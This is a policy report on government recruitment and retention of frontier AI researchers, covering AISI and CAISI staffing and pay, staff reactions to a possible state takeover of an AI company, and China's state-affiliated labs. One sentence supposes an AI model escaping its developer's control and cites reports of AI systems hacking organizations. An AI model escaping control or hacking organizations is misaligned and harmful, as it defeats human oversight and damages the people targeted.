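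The most direct evidence, a CSET survey, is less encouraging. CSET asked what would make people more willing to work on a Pentagon AI project, and an increased threat from foreign adversaries was among the less popular choices, behind global benefit and defensive applications. Of the respondents already positive about Pentagon work, 40% chose it, compared with only 9% (three of 33) of those who were negative. A foreign threat would therefore make willing people keener without converting many opponents. The neutral respondents matter most, since they made up nearly two-fifths of the sample, but Aiken and colleagues do not report their answers separately.

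Researchers may also disagree with the government about what counts as an emergency. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was to manage 13 problems with AI over the next ten years. They rated the risks from US-China competition lowest, at about 1.8 out of 3, while the public rated them 2.5. The wording may explain part of the gap, because some researchers may have thought the danger was real but that companies and governments could do little to manage it.

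A war can even make recruitment harder. DeepMind's staff in London cited the US government's "capricious Iran war", along with its treatment of Anthropic, as evidence that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner". They are a small and unusually critical group, and many are not American. But their reaction fits the RAND result, since RAND's respondents approved of defending allies against an attack and the DeepMind staff did not see the Iran war as that kind of defence. An invasion of an ally would probably bring in many more researchers than a war they thought the United States had chosen.

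An emergency caused by AI itself, such as a model escaping its developer's control, might attract a different group. Engels and Chughtai both cited reports of AI systems hacking organizations as a reason for their decisions. People like them might join a government effort to contain dangerous systems, but would be much less likely to join one that responded by racing to build a more powerful model.

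The idea that an emergency would solve the recruitment problem would be weaker if applications to CAISI and the military's technology units stayed flat after a serious attack on the United States or an ally. It would also be weaker if applications rose only for defensive work while laboratories that built offensive systems stayed short of people, or if people volunteered in the first weeks but returned to their companies within a few months, as many of the Los Alamos scientists returned to universities after the war.

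The government could partly test, before any emergency, whether a foreign threat would make researchers more willing to work for it. It could describe several specific crises to researchers at frontier companies, offer each of them a real post with a stated salary, and ask them to commit to a reserve list. Signing up would only be a promise, but it would be much better evidence than a survey answer.

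## Staffing and turnover at the British and American AI testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, offer jobs to people with frontier AI experience. Both test frontier models, often before release. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither agency can order them to change a model. The agencies recruit from much the same small pool, but AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

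The British government launched AISI in 2023, and the Biden administration created CAISI. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025. In 2026 the Trump administration again renamed CAISI, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Pay and hiring at AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, or nearly two years of the current budget, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase will depend on how quickly AISI spends the money.

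Ordinary civil-service salaries are too low for these jobs, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a "technical allowance". *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI advertisement for researchers who try to defeat models' safeguards, lists total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. At the lowest level, a civil-service salary of £39,850 comes with an allowance of at least £25,150. At the highest, an allowance of £70,395 almost doubles a salary of £74,605. AISI also makes pension contributions equal to 28.97% of the civil-service salary. The allowance raises pay for a few specialists without changing anyone else's pay scale.

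The maximum salary is about £145,000 ($193,000 at roughly $1.33 to the pound). This is less than a fifth of the approximately £795,000 OpenAI spent on wages per London employee in 2025, excluding shares.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Non-technical recruits must meet the usual civil-service nationality rules. Everyone on the Misuse Red Team needs a criminal record check and basic security screening before they start. AISI also strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A foreign researcher could therefore join AISI within months of moving to London but might have to wait years to do classified work.

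Candidates for technical jobs take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. Late in 2026 AISI had no technical vacancies, perhaps because it had filled its posts or was waiting for the new funding.

### Why senior researchers joined

Several of AISI's leaders came from frontier companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. She has also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI in April 2024.

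Irving gives two main reasons for his move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks. He also thought he could do more good at AISI than on a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He was also relieved to leave company work, because safety research there can speed up AI as well as make it safer.

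AISI published that essay to attract recruits, so it was unlikely to dwell on the drawbacks. But after deciding to leave, Irving repeated his reasons in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) and called the job his favorite so far. He said that government friction had in many ways decreased because good results had earned AISI more freedom to do things differently.

When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical safety work because companies had better access to frontier models. He later concluded that company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies and that outsiders can contribute much more than he had thought. This argument helps AISI recruit, but it helps nonprofits such as METR just as much. Irving wrote that some of AISI's work is good because it is a government body, and some because it is an independent research organization full of talented people.

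AISI also lets staff publish and work with outside researchers, which removes one of the common objections to government research.

### Departures and burnout

Irving left in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a nonprofit that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to keep advising AISI. Yarin Gal, a professor, has also left his post as a research director.

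AISI has had little more continuity at the top than CAISI, but there seem to be no reports of ministers forcing anyone out. Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, was promoted in 2025 to a senior AI post in the institute's parent department. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026 and shared the role with Nate Burnikell by November.

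According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress. The FT's sources attributed the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and fears about how quickly the technology was advancing. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

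The report gave no total and described similar stress at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But companies decide when to release their models, so AISI has limited control over its deadlines. The sense of mission that attracts people to AISI may also contribute to their exhaustion. AISI doesn't seem to publish how many staff leave each year, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is.

### CAISI's jobs and budget

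CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this is about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

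CAISI does not seem to publish its headcount. If Transformer's ratio also holds for technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30 technical staff, near the bottom of the 25 to 50 overseers estimated earlier for a contract-based program. But CAISI's staff also write guidelines, work on voluntary standards and assess foreign models, so probably fewer than 30 are available to test American models.

*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a job listing from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, offers a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The top of that range is about the same as AISI's, and the bottom is about $35,000 higher. CAISI also has an office in San Francisco, so recruits from the big companies may not have to move. However, Anthropic pays far more for somewhat similar work on its Frontier Red Team.

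CAISI used direct hire for the Frontier Assessment job, but the other rules suit an ordinary office better than a research laboratory. Applicants need "IT-related" experience that demonstrates, among other things, customer service. Education does not count toward the qualifications, and staff read only the first two pages of a résumé. Recruits must pass a drug test and make annual financial disclosures. They may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. CAISI can extend the appointment to a maximum of four years without another competition.

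Citizenship and clearance rules further reduce the number of eligible candidates. NIST's notice for an AI research scientist, *Apply on USAJobs*, requires US citizenship. For a job assessing models' hacking abilities, CAISI required applicants to have a current Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material. Requiring a current clearance avoids months of waiting for one to be granted, but it excludes almost everyone who has spent their career at AI companies.

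CAISI can also bring people in without a federal appointment. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and joint work with nonprofits. Transformer reports that many consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led alignment research on OpenAI's models.

### Two directors in four months

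In April 2026 CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, but he left after four days. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company over military uses of AI.

The effect on recruitment probably goes well beyond one post. Nearly everyone with recent frontier experience has worked for one of a few companies. Candidates can sell shares to resolve a financial conflict of interest, but they cannot change their past employers or predict which of those companies the White House will be angry with next year.

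Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after three months. The administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third testing chief the administration lost in about a year. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST director Arvind Raman became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

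CAISI was losing influence over the same period. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role in the June decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's newest models, although its staff seem to have tested one of them days earlier. That month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. Influence is one of the few things a government can offer that companies cannot, so these decisions weakened one of CAISI's best arguments to recruits.

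In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarized a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

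Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both may be right, since a testing body in the White House could have more say over decisions but less freedom to publish. The Associated Press reported departures from CAISI but did not say how many.

### What differs between the two

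| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million), before the new £120 million | $10 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Perhaps 30 |
| Advertised technical pay | About $86,000 to $193,000 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| Nationality | Almost any | US citizens |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | Acting director only |

The institutes probably differ in size because of total funding, not salaries. AISI could pay 100 people its top rate, with pensions, for about £17 million, a quarter of its budget. CAISI would spend $5.9 million before benefits, more than half of its $10 million, to pay 30 people at the top of its range. Permission to pay more would not help CAISI much, because 25 testers at the $400,000 that President Trump approved for investment specialists would use up all its funding.

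The freedom of Britain's AISI to hire foreigners also matters, since perhaps half of the suitable researchers in the United States are not citizens. But Britain would have little choice but to hire foreigners anyway, because it has fewer AI companies to recruit from.

AISI has also had more political protection. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in July 2026. Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee about a warning from AISI, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In that warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than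 people's ability to control it. AISI researchers can reasonably hope that the prime minister will read their work.

Access to models is the one area where the American agency may now have the advantage. In July, Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in their latest models and CAISI with none. But Anthropic then withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from every organization outside the United States. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If AISI loses access more often, it will struggle more to recruit, because early access to frontier models is one of the main things it offers researchers.

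The two agencies differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference matters. London is also a different job market from San Francisco, where someone who turns down CAISI may have an offer from Anthropic nearby.

### Testing models and building them

AISI shows that a government can employ 100 or more technical specialists at salaries far below company pay. This is encouraging for a program that needs 50 overseers, but it is much weaker evidence that a state laboratory could hire the staff it needs, because neither AISI nor CAISI builds frontier models. AISI asks its misuse researchers for experience with language models and a record of good publications. It doesn't need people who can lead a very large training run, who are much rarer.

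Irving left a company partly because he was uneasy about helping to speed up AI. People who joined AISI for similar reasons might refuse to work at a state laboratory that raced to build the most capable model. Some might accept if they thought a government would be more careful than a company, but neither agency has had to ask its staff to do such work.

### The funding bill in Congress

A pending bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in summer 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year, FedScoop reports. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

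Kratsios told the committee that CAISI could use more money, partly to recruit testing experts for tours of duty.

The bill's $20 million would pay the 50 overseers costed earlier at $400,000 each but leave nothing for computing. A budget of $100 million, slightly more than AISI's current one, would leave $80 million after their salaries. The bill would also make CAISI harder to abolish, but Burns lost his job because of his previous employer, not because of CAISI's legal status.

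## What staff might do if the state took over an AI company

Instead of recruiting frontier researchers, the government could take over a company that employs them, but it would then need to keep them. No government has taken over a frontier AI company, so the closest evidence comes from other takeovers and from a staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023.

### Nationalization, merger and control by order

Under full nationalization, the state would own the company and could change its managers, pay scales and purpose. A president probably could not do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The government must also pay owners fairly for property it takes, and Anthropic was worth well over $1 trillion when it listed in November 2026.

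Nationalizing a company does not necessarily make its staff civil servants. The US government owned nearly 80% of the insurer AIG after rescuing it in 2008, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG Executive Quits Over Pay Limits* (2010), but AIG's employees still worked for AIG.

A merger would put the research groups of several companies into one laboratory under state direction, perhaps with a contractor as employer, as at Los Alamos. Staff would get new managers, colleagues and methods all at once, but they would have fewer rival companies to join if they left. If the merger included all five of the best-resourced American developers, anyone who resigned would have to join a smaller company, start one or go abroad.

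The government could also control a company by contract or order. The company would keep its shareholders, managers and pay, but officials would decide some of what it could research, release or sell. Staff would have the least reason to leave under this arrangement, because they would keep the same employer and shares.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) recently used this lighter kind of control when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research because it feared that AI was close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. It wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request in December 2026, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

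Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic complied. Reuters reported that both companies and Google had paused, Anthropic in October (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). But OpenAI and Anthropic argued in a joint statement on December 5 that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They appeared to confirm that they were still running encryption tests (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*). They may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing other tests, but nobody has confirmed this.

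*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The government bought no shares and hired nobody, and there seem to be no public reports of researchers resigning over the request. However, the request covered one narrow subject, and stopping research takes much less cooperation from staff than directing it. Officials who wanted a better model would need the researchers' ideas as well as their compliance.

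The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for industry staff who do sensitive code-breaking work. That would affect them more directly, because companies would have to move most non-citizens to other work.

### Departures after start-up acquisitions

The best data on employees whose employer changes owner without their choosing it come from American technology start-ups. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used census records on 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011 to compare 230,000 acquired workers with regular hires who joined the same buyers that year, matched by age, gender and earnings. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap then narrowed.

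Kim argues that this happened because the acquired workers had not chosen their new employer. To test this, he estimated how entrepreneurial each firm was from whether its former employees had moved to young companies or established ones. Acquired workers were much more likely to leave if the buyer was less entrepreneurial than their start-up. A similar mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who had accepted it when they took the job. A federal agency would probably be a very large mismatch for staff at an AI company.

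The best-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year on, perhaps because they were waiting for shares to vest. Low turnover in the first year after a takeover would therefore not show that the state had kept its best researchers.

The 34% is too low in one respect, because Kim excluded the roughly 10% of acquired workers who left the buyer within two quarters. With them included, about 41% had gone by the end of the first year. But the data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, and a government that took over a laboratory to get its staff would dismiss few of them. The start-ups were also small, averaging about 60 of these workers each.

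In the published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the gap was smaller when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. A government could try to arrange both. Each earlier acquisition the buyer had made also reduced the departures associated with a mismatch by about 0.9 percentage points, but the government would be taking over an AI company for the first time.

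### The OpenAI letter

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of November 20, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted one signatory, the research scientist Noam Brown, as saying that without Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Altman returned within days, so almost nobody had to carry out the threat.

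The 97% who signed had other places to work. Microsoft was one option, and the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, including those on US visas, according to Fortune (2023). They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman, according to Fortune.

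Later accounts suggest that many signatories would not have left. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech reported that some staff had felt pressure to sign and that most did not want to work for Microsoft.

The letter is therefore good evidence that staff can organize quickly, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many would resign after a takeover. A government should expect a similar letter within days, before it has decided what to offer staff. If the takeover threatened the value of employees' shares, they would again have a financial reason to sign.

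### Pay limits at rescued companies

In 2009 the Treasury appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to set executive pay at seven companies that had received exceptional federal aid, including AIG and Bank of America. In rulings that October, he cut their top executives' total pay by an average of about 50% from 2008 levels (Allen 2010, *Despite Pay Limits, Executives Remain at Bailed-Out Firms*). Feinberg (2010) reported that 84% of the executives covered by those rulings stayed until the next ones, in March 2010. He advised being sceptical of claims that large changes to pay would drive people out.

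The 84% retention figure covers only five months, which makes it less reassuring. At that rate, about 34% would leave in a year, the same as in Kim's first year. The figure also excludes everyone who left before the first ruling. Only 13 of AIG's 25 best-paid executives and 14 of Bank of America's remained by then, according to press figures in Marginal Revolution's *Gone, gone, gone* (2009). If AIG's 13 stayed at the average rate, about 11 of the original 25 would have remained in March.

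Some of the early leavers probably lost their jobs because of the crisis itself. But Allen notes that a weak economy may have kept people from leaving, whereas AI researchers now have many other offers.

Some people at AIG, like some at OpenAI, threatened to leave and then stayed. Late in 2009 five senior executives gave written notice that they were prepared to quit if Feinberg cut their pay significantly, but two changed their minds over a weekend, according to Insurance Times' *Five execs threaten to quite by year end over pay cuts*. A lawyer for about 20 employees of AIG's financial products unit said many of them were also ready to leave, according to ABC News' *Shudder on the Street* (2009). Insurance Journal reported in January that one executive had quit over the pay limits.

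A broader study of 263 banks found that executive turnover was higher at banks that took federal rescue money, which came with pay limits, than at banks that refused it. The performance of the banks that took the money did not suffer, according to Boston College. But a bank can probably replace a senior manager more easily than an AI lab can replace someone who knows why its training runs fail.

Higher salaries can make up for some lost incentive pay. When the European Union capped bankers' bonuses as a share of their pay, banks raised fixed pay, and Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that this was enough to retain the vast majority of executives below the chief executive. A state that wiped out researchers' shares could also raise their salaries, but it would need permission to pay far above the federal limits.

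### How a researcher would leave

Normally, the main thing that keeps a researcher from resigning is that she would lose her unvested shares. A takeover could remove that obstacle by making the shares worthless, in which case she would lose nothing by leaving, or by paying them all out at once, which would make her rich and free to go. The shares would give her a reason to stay only if the government preserved both their value and their vesting schedule.

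A researcher who resigned in California could join a competitor almost at once, because state law voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which forbid an employee to work for a rival. Since 2024 this has covered agreements signed in other states. The law makes an exception for owners who sell their stake in a business, so the government might be able to restrict founders when it bought their shares. California courts have refused to apply the exception where a company gave an employee a small shareholding as a pretext. Congress could override the state's law, but a ban on working for competitors might cause the resignations it was meant to prevent. In London, where many of Google DeepMind's staff work, courts enforce reasonable non-competes.

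Employees who leave may take their skills but not their employer's files or secret methods. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who later worked for Uber, to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars. President Trump pardoned him before he served it. Trade secret theft is much harder to prove when the secret is an idea the person remembers.

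Researchers on H-1B visas usually have up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or leave the United States. This deadline makes resigning riskier, but it may also push them toward foreign employers. A friendly government that offered quick visas and computing power could recruit a whole team.

Export rules could limit what a researcher does abroad. The government can require a license before anyone shares controlled technology with a foreign employer, even from memory. It can also restrict the work itself, as it did in October 2022, when the Commerce Department required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some companies quickly withdrew their American staff. But the rules on technology don't cover published research or general skill, and officials would struggle to distinguish general skill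 in training models from a controlled method.

Anyone who has held a security clearance has a lifelong duty to protect classified information, and often needs official review before publishing. Researchers who resigned before signing a secrecy agreement would not have accepted that duty. The government would therefore want staff to sign early, but some might resign when asked.

### Persuading staff to stay

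The most direct way to retain staff would be to honor their existing equity. The government could convert each unvested share into a fixed sum and pay it on the original vesting date. At the earlier average of $25 million per Anthropic employee, this would cost about $25 billion for 1,000 researchers, and more if they held more than the average. It would replace what they already expected to receive but not the chance of further gains in the share price, which new retention bonuses could partly replace.

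Such payments would be politically vulnerable. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in retention awards to roughly 400 people in the unit most responsible for its losses. Lawyers concluded that the contracts were binding, but after a public outcry AIG asked everyone who had received over $100,000 to return half. Employees pledged about $45 million and had repaid just over $19 million by the end of August. AI researchers would not have caused a financial crisis, but $25 billion is about 150 times what AIG paid. A law that fixed the payments in advance would be safer than an official's promise.

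The government could keep the company's managers at no extra cost. When Truman seized the steel mills, he told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The OpenAI revolt and Kim's result on founders both suggest that this would help retain staff. But a government that takes over a company usually wants to change something, and the managers who resisted the change might be the ones the staff trusted most.

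Limits on military use would matter to many researchers, who object much more to autonomous weapons than to defensive work. The government could put weapons work in a separate unit and promise staff that they could refuse to join it. Researchers might not believe the promise, since a later president could withdraw it. Congress could write the right to refuse into law, which would be harder to reverse, but the law could not guarantee how the military would use a finished model.

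### Forcing staff to stay

The president has little existing power to make researchers stay. The Defense Production Act lets him require companies to put defense orders first, but it excludes employment contracts. Even a wartime law from 1943, which made it a crime to organize strikes in plants the government had seized, did not apply to individuals who simply stopped work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and courts do not normally order people to return to a job they have quit.

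Conscription is the main exception to employees' freedom to quit. The Army drafted young technicians and sent them back to Los Alamos, and the Supreme Court has upheld the military draft. The draft power lapsed in 1973, so Congress would have to restore it. A draft aimed at the employees of a few companies would be much harder to defend than a general one, and it would not include people on temporary work visas.

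The government could instead offer staff money in return for a commitment to serve for several years, much as the Air Force requires a period of service from pilots in return for their training. This is easier to justify if staff can refuse without losing what they already have. If the state took away their shares and then offered them back in exchange for three years' work, few people would regard the agreement as voluntary.

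Travel limits are legally easier to impose on citizens than on foreigners. In 1981, in a case about a former CIA officer, the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's power to revoke a passport on national security grounds. But foreign researchers have passports from their own countries, and stopping them from going home would be far more extreme. It would also be a warning to foreign scientists considering jobs in the United States.

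The argument for forcing researchers to stay is strongest in a war, when a researcher who left with a critical method could help the enemy and the state already compels soldiers to risk their lives. But these researchers accepted civilian jobs, and some chose their company because it limited military work. Coercion may also fail, because an unwilling researcher can come to work every day and contribute no ideas, and her managers may be unable to tell. She might also have access to the model weights, which would make her resentment a security risk.

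### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

The scenarios below assume that the government takes over a company with 1,000 research staff, including a core of 40. The low departure rate is the one Kim found for ordinary hires. It is also close to Anthropic's past turnover, since Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, which implies a loss of about 11% a year. The middle rate is the one Kim found for acquired workers. The high rate of 60% is a guess.

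For the core, the smaller number is based on the same departure rate as for everyone else, and the larger one on a rate 1.5 times as high, because top earners in Kim's study were more likely to leave. The last column applies the earlier estimate that 43% of researchers could eventually get a Top Secret clearance.

| Scenario | Leave in the first year | Core staff who leave | Researchers left | Left if all work were Top Secret |
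|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: same managers, equity honored, civilian purpose | 120 | 5 to 7 | 880 | About 380 |
| Middle: equity honored, new managers or a merger | 340 | 14 to 20 | 660 | About 285 |
| High: shares lost, federal pay, weapons work | 600 | 24 to 36 | 400 | About 170 |

If the state controlled the company by contract or order, staff would probably leave at close to the low rate, unless the orders changed the purpose of the main research. If the state nationalized the company and paid staff fairly but put officials in charge, the middle rate seems a reasonable guess.

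In the high scenario, the state would still own the chips and the finished models, and 400 people might be enough to keep the models running. They would probably struggle to train a better model after losing most of the core. A takeover is therefore much more likely to succeed if the government wants to control an existing model than if it wants to stay ahead of competitors.

Replacing people would be slow. In the middle scenario, the laboratory would need 340 recruits. At the clearance rates estimated earlier, about 2,000 people would have to accept offers for that many to start Top Secret work within six months.

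If all the work were classified, more people could lose access to it than would resign. In the low scenario, 120 researchers would leave by choice and another 500 would lose access.

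## How Chinese state-affiliated laboratories recruit

China's national and city governments have spent most of a decade funding laboratories outside the civil service that can pay market salaries and share professors with universities. These laboratories have attracted eminent scientists and trained many younger ones. But private companies, which the state has not taken over, build China's leading models, and former laboratory staff run some of these companies.

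### The new-type research institution

Officials call such a laboratory a "new-type research and development institution". The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) set out how one should work. It is an independent legal body that can register as a nonprofit, a company or a public institution (a state body whose staff are not civil servants). It can receive government funds and earn money from contracts. A board chooses the director and reviews the budget and pay. The institution recruits openly, bases wages on the market and can reward inventors with shares in what they develop. University staff can work there part-time under contract.

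The ministry's rules do not cap salaries, whereas the U.S. government normally reimburses a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for no more than $695,000 per person. Other Chinese rules may still restrict pay, especially at laboratories registered as public institutions.

The government still has a great deal of control. Each institution must have a Communist Party organization, and whoever sets up the institution can dissolve it. Ordinary state research institutes are under tighter political control because their directors mostly work under a Party committee instead of a board, according to Xu and colleagues (2025). This difference may be shrinking, because the Party has decided to let public research institutes try managing themselves more like companies.

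### Five laboratories

China chose to set up regional AI laboratories, funded by rich city governments, rather than a few national ones, according to The Diplomat (2023). The table shows five of the best known.

| Laboratory | City | Founded | Main backers | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab | Hangzhou | 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Wang Jian, founder of Alibaba's cloud business |
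| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing | 2018 | Beijing city, science ministry | Wang Zhongyuan, formerly of Microsoft Research Asia and Facebook |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen | 2018 | Shenzhen city, Guangdong province | Gao Wen, a Peking University professor |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Beijing | 2020 | Beijing city, science ministry, leading universities | Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) |
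| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | 2020 | Shanghai city | Zhou Bowen, formerly of IBM and the online retailer JD.com |

Few comparable public figures exist on these laboratories' budgets, staff numbers and salaries, so their recruitment methods are easier to describe than their recruitment spending or how many people they keep.

Beijing alone has ten new-type institutions, in fields from quantum technology to brain science. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), they get stable long-term funding, and their researchers have more freedom than usual to choose topics and spend money. The city is describing its own policy, but stable funding could plausibly attract professors who would otherwise spend much of their time applying for grants.

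### Talent plans and the K visa

The best-known recruitment program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and brought in more than 7,000 scientists and entrepreneurs within a decade. It gave full-time recruits a one-time payment of about 1 million yuan, and many also got research grants and help with housing. Some participants kept their foreign jobs. CSET (2019) lists such "dual base" arrangements, in which a researcher has a laboratory in each country, among a dozen ways China gained access to foreign technology.

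The most generous contracts could compete with American companies' salaries. According to US prosecutors, Wuhan University of Technology promised the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators about the arrangement.

China largely stopped mentioning its Thousand Talents Plan in public after American investigations began in 2018. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming, which the industry ministry oversees, typically paid signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and helped recruits buy homes. Cities have had their own plans. Shenzhen's Peacock Plan, for example, paid individuals 1.6 million to 3 million yuan over five years.

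A Qiming bonus is worth about a year's salary at an American AI company, but less than 3% of the average Anthropic employee's unvested shares and paper gains. It is therefore much more likely to persuade a professor than an established frontier researcher.

The evidence on scientists in general fits this. In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?*, Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) studied the plan's branch for younger scientists. Before returning, the recruits were very good but, as a group, below the top tier. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams.

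In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology. Unlike H-1B applicants in the United States, they do not need an employer to sponsor them. The visa allows research exchanges and business activities, though the first rules barely covered ordinary jobs. Most returning researchers are Chinese citizens and do not need a visa. The K visa could help those who became Americans, since China does not recognize dual nationality, but many of them are too senior for it.

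### Joint posts, doctoral students and computing

A joint post lets a laboratory hire a professor without asking him to give up his university career, and it gives the laboratory access to his students. Universities can attract prominent foreign scientists themselves. In July 2026 Omar Yaghi, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, left Berkeley to lead a new institute for AI in chemistry and materials at Tsinghua University, according to The Wire China's *Tsinghua’s Central Role in China’s AI Revolution* (2026).

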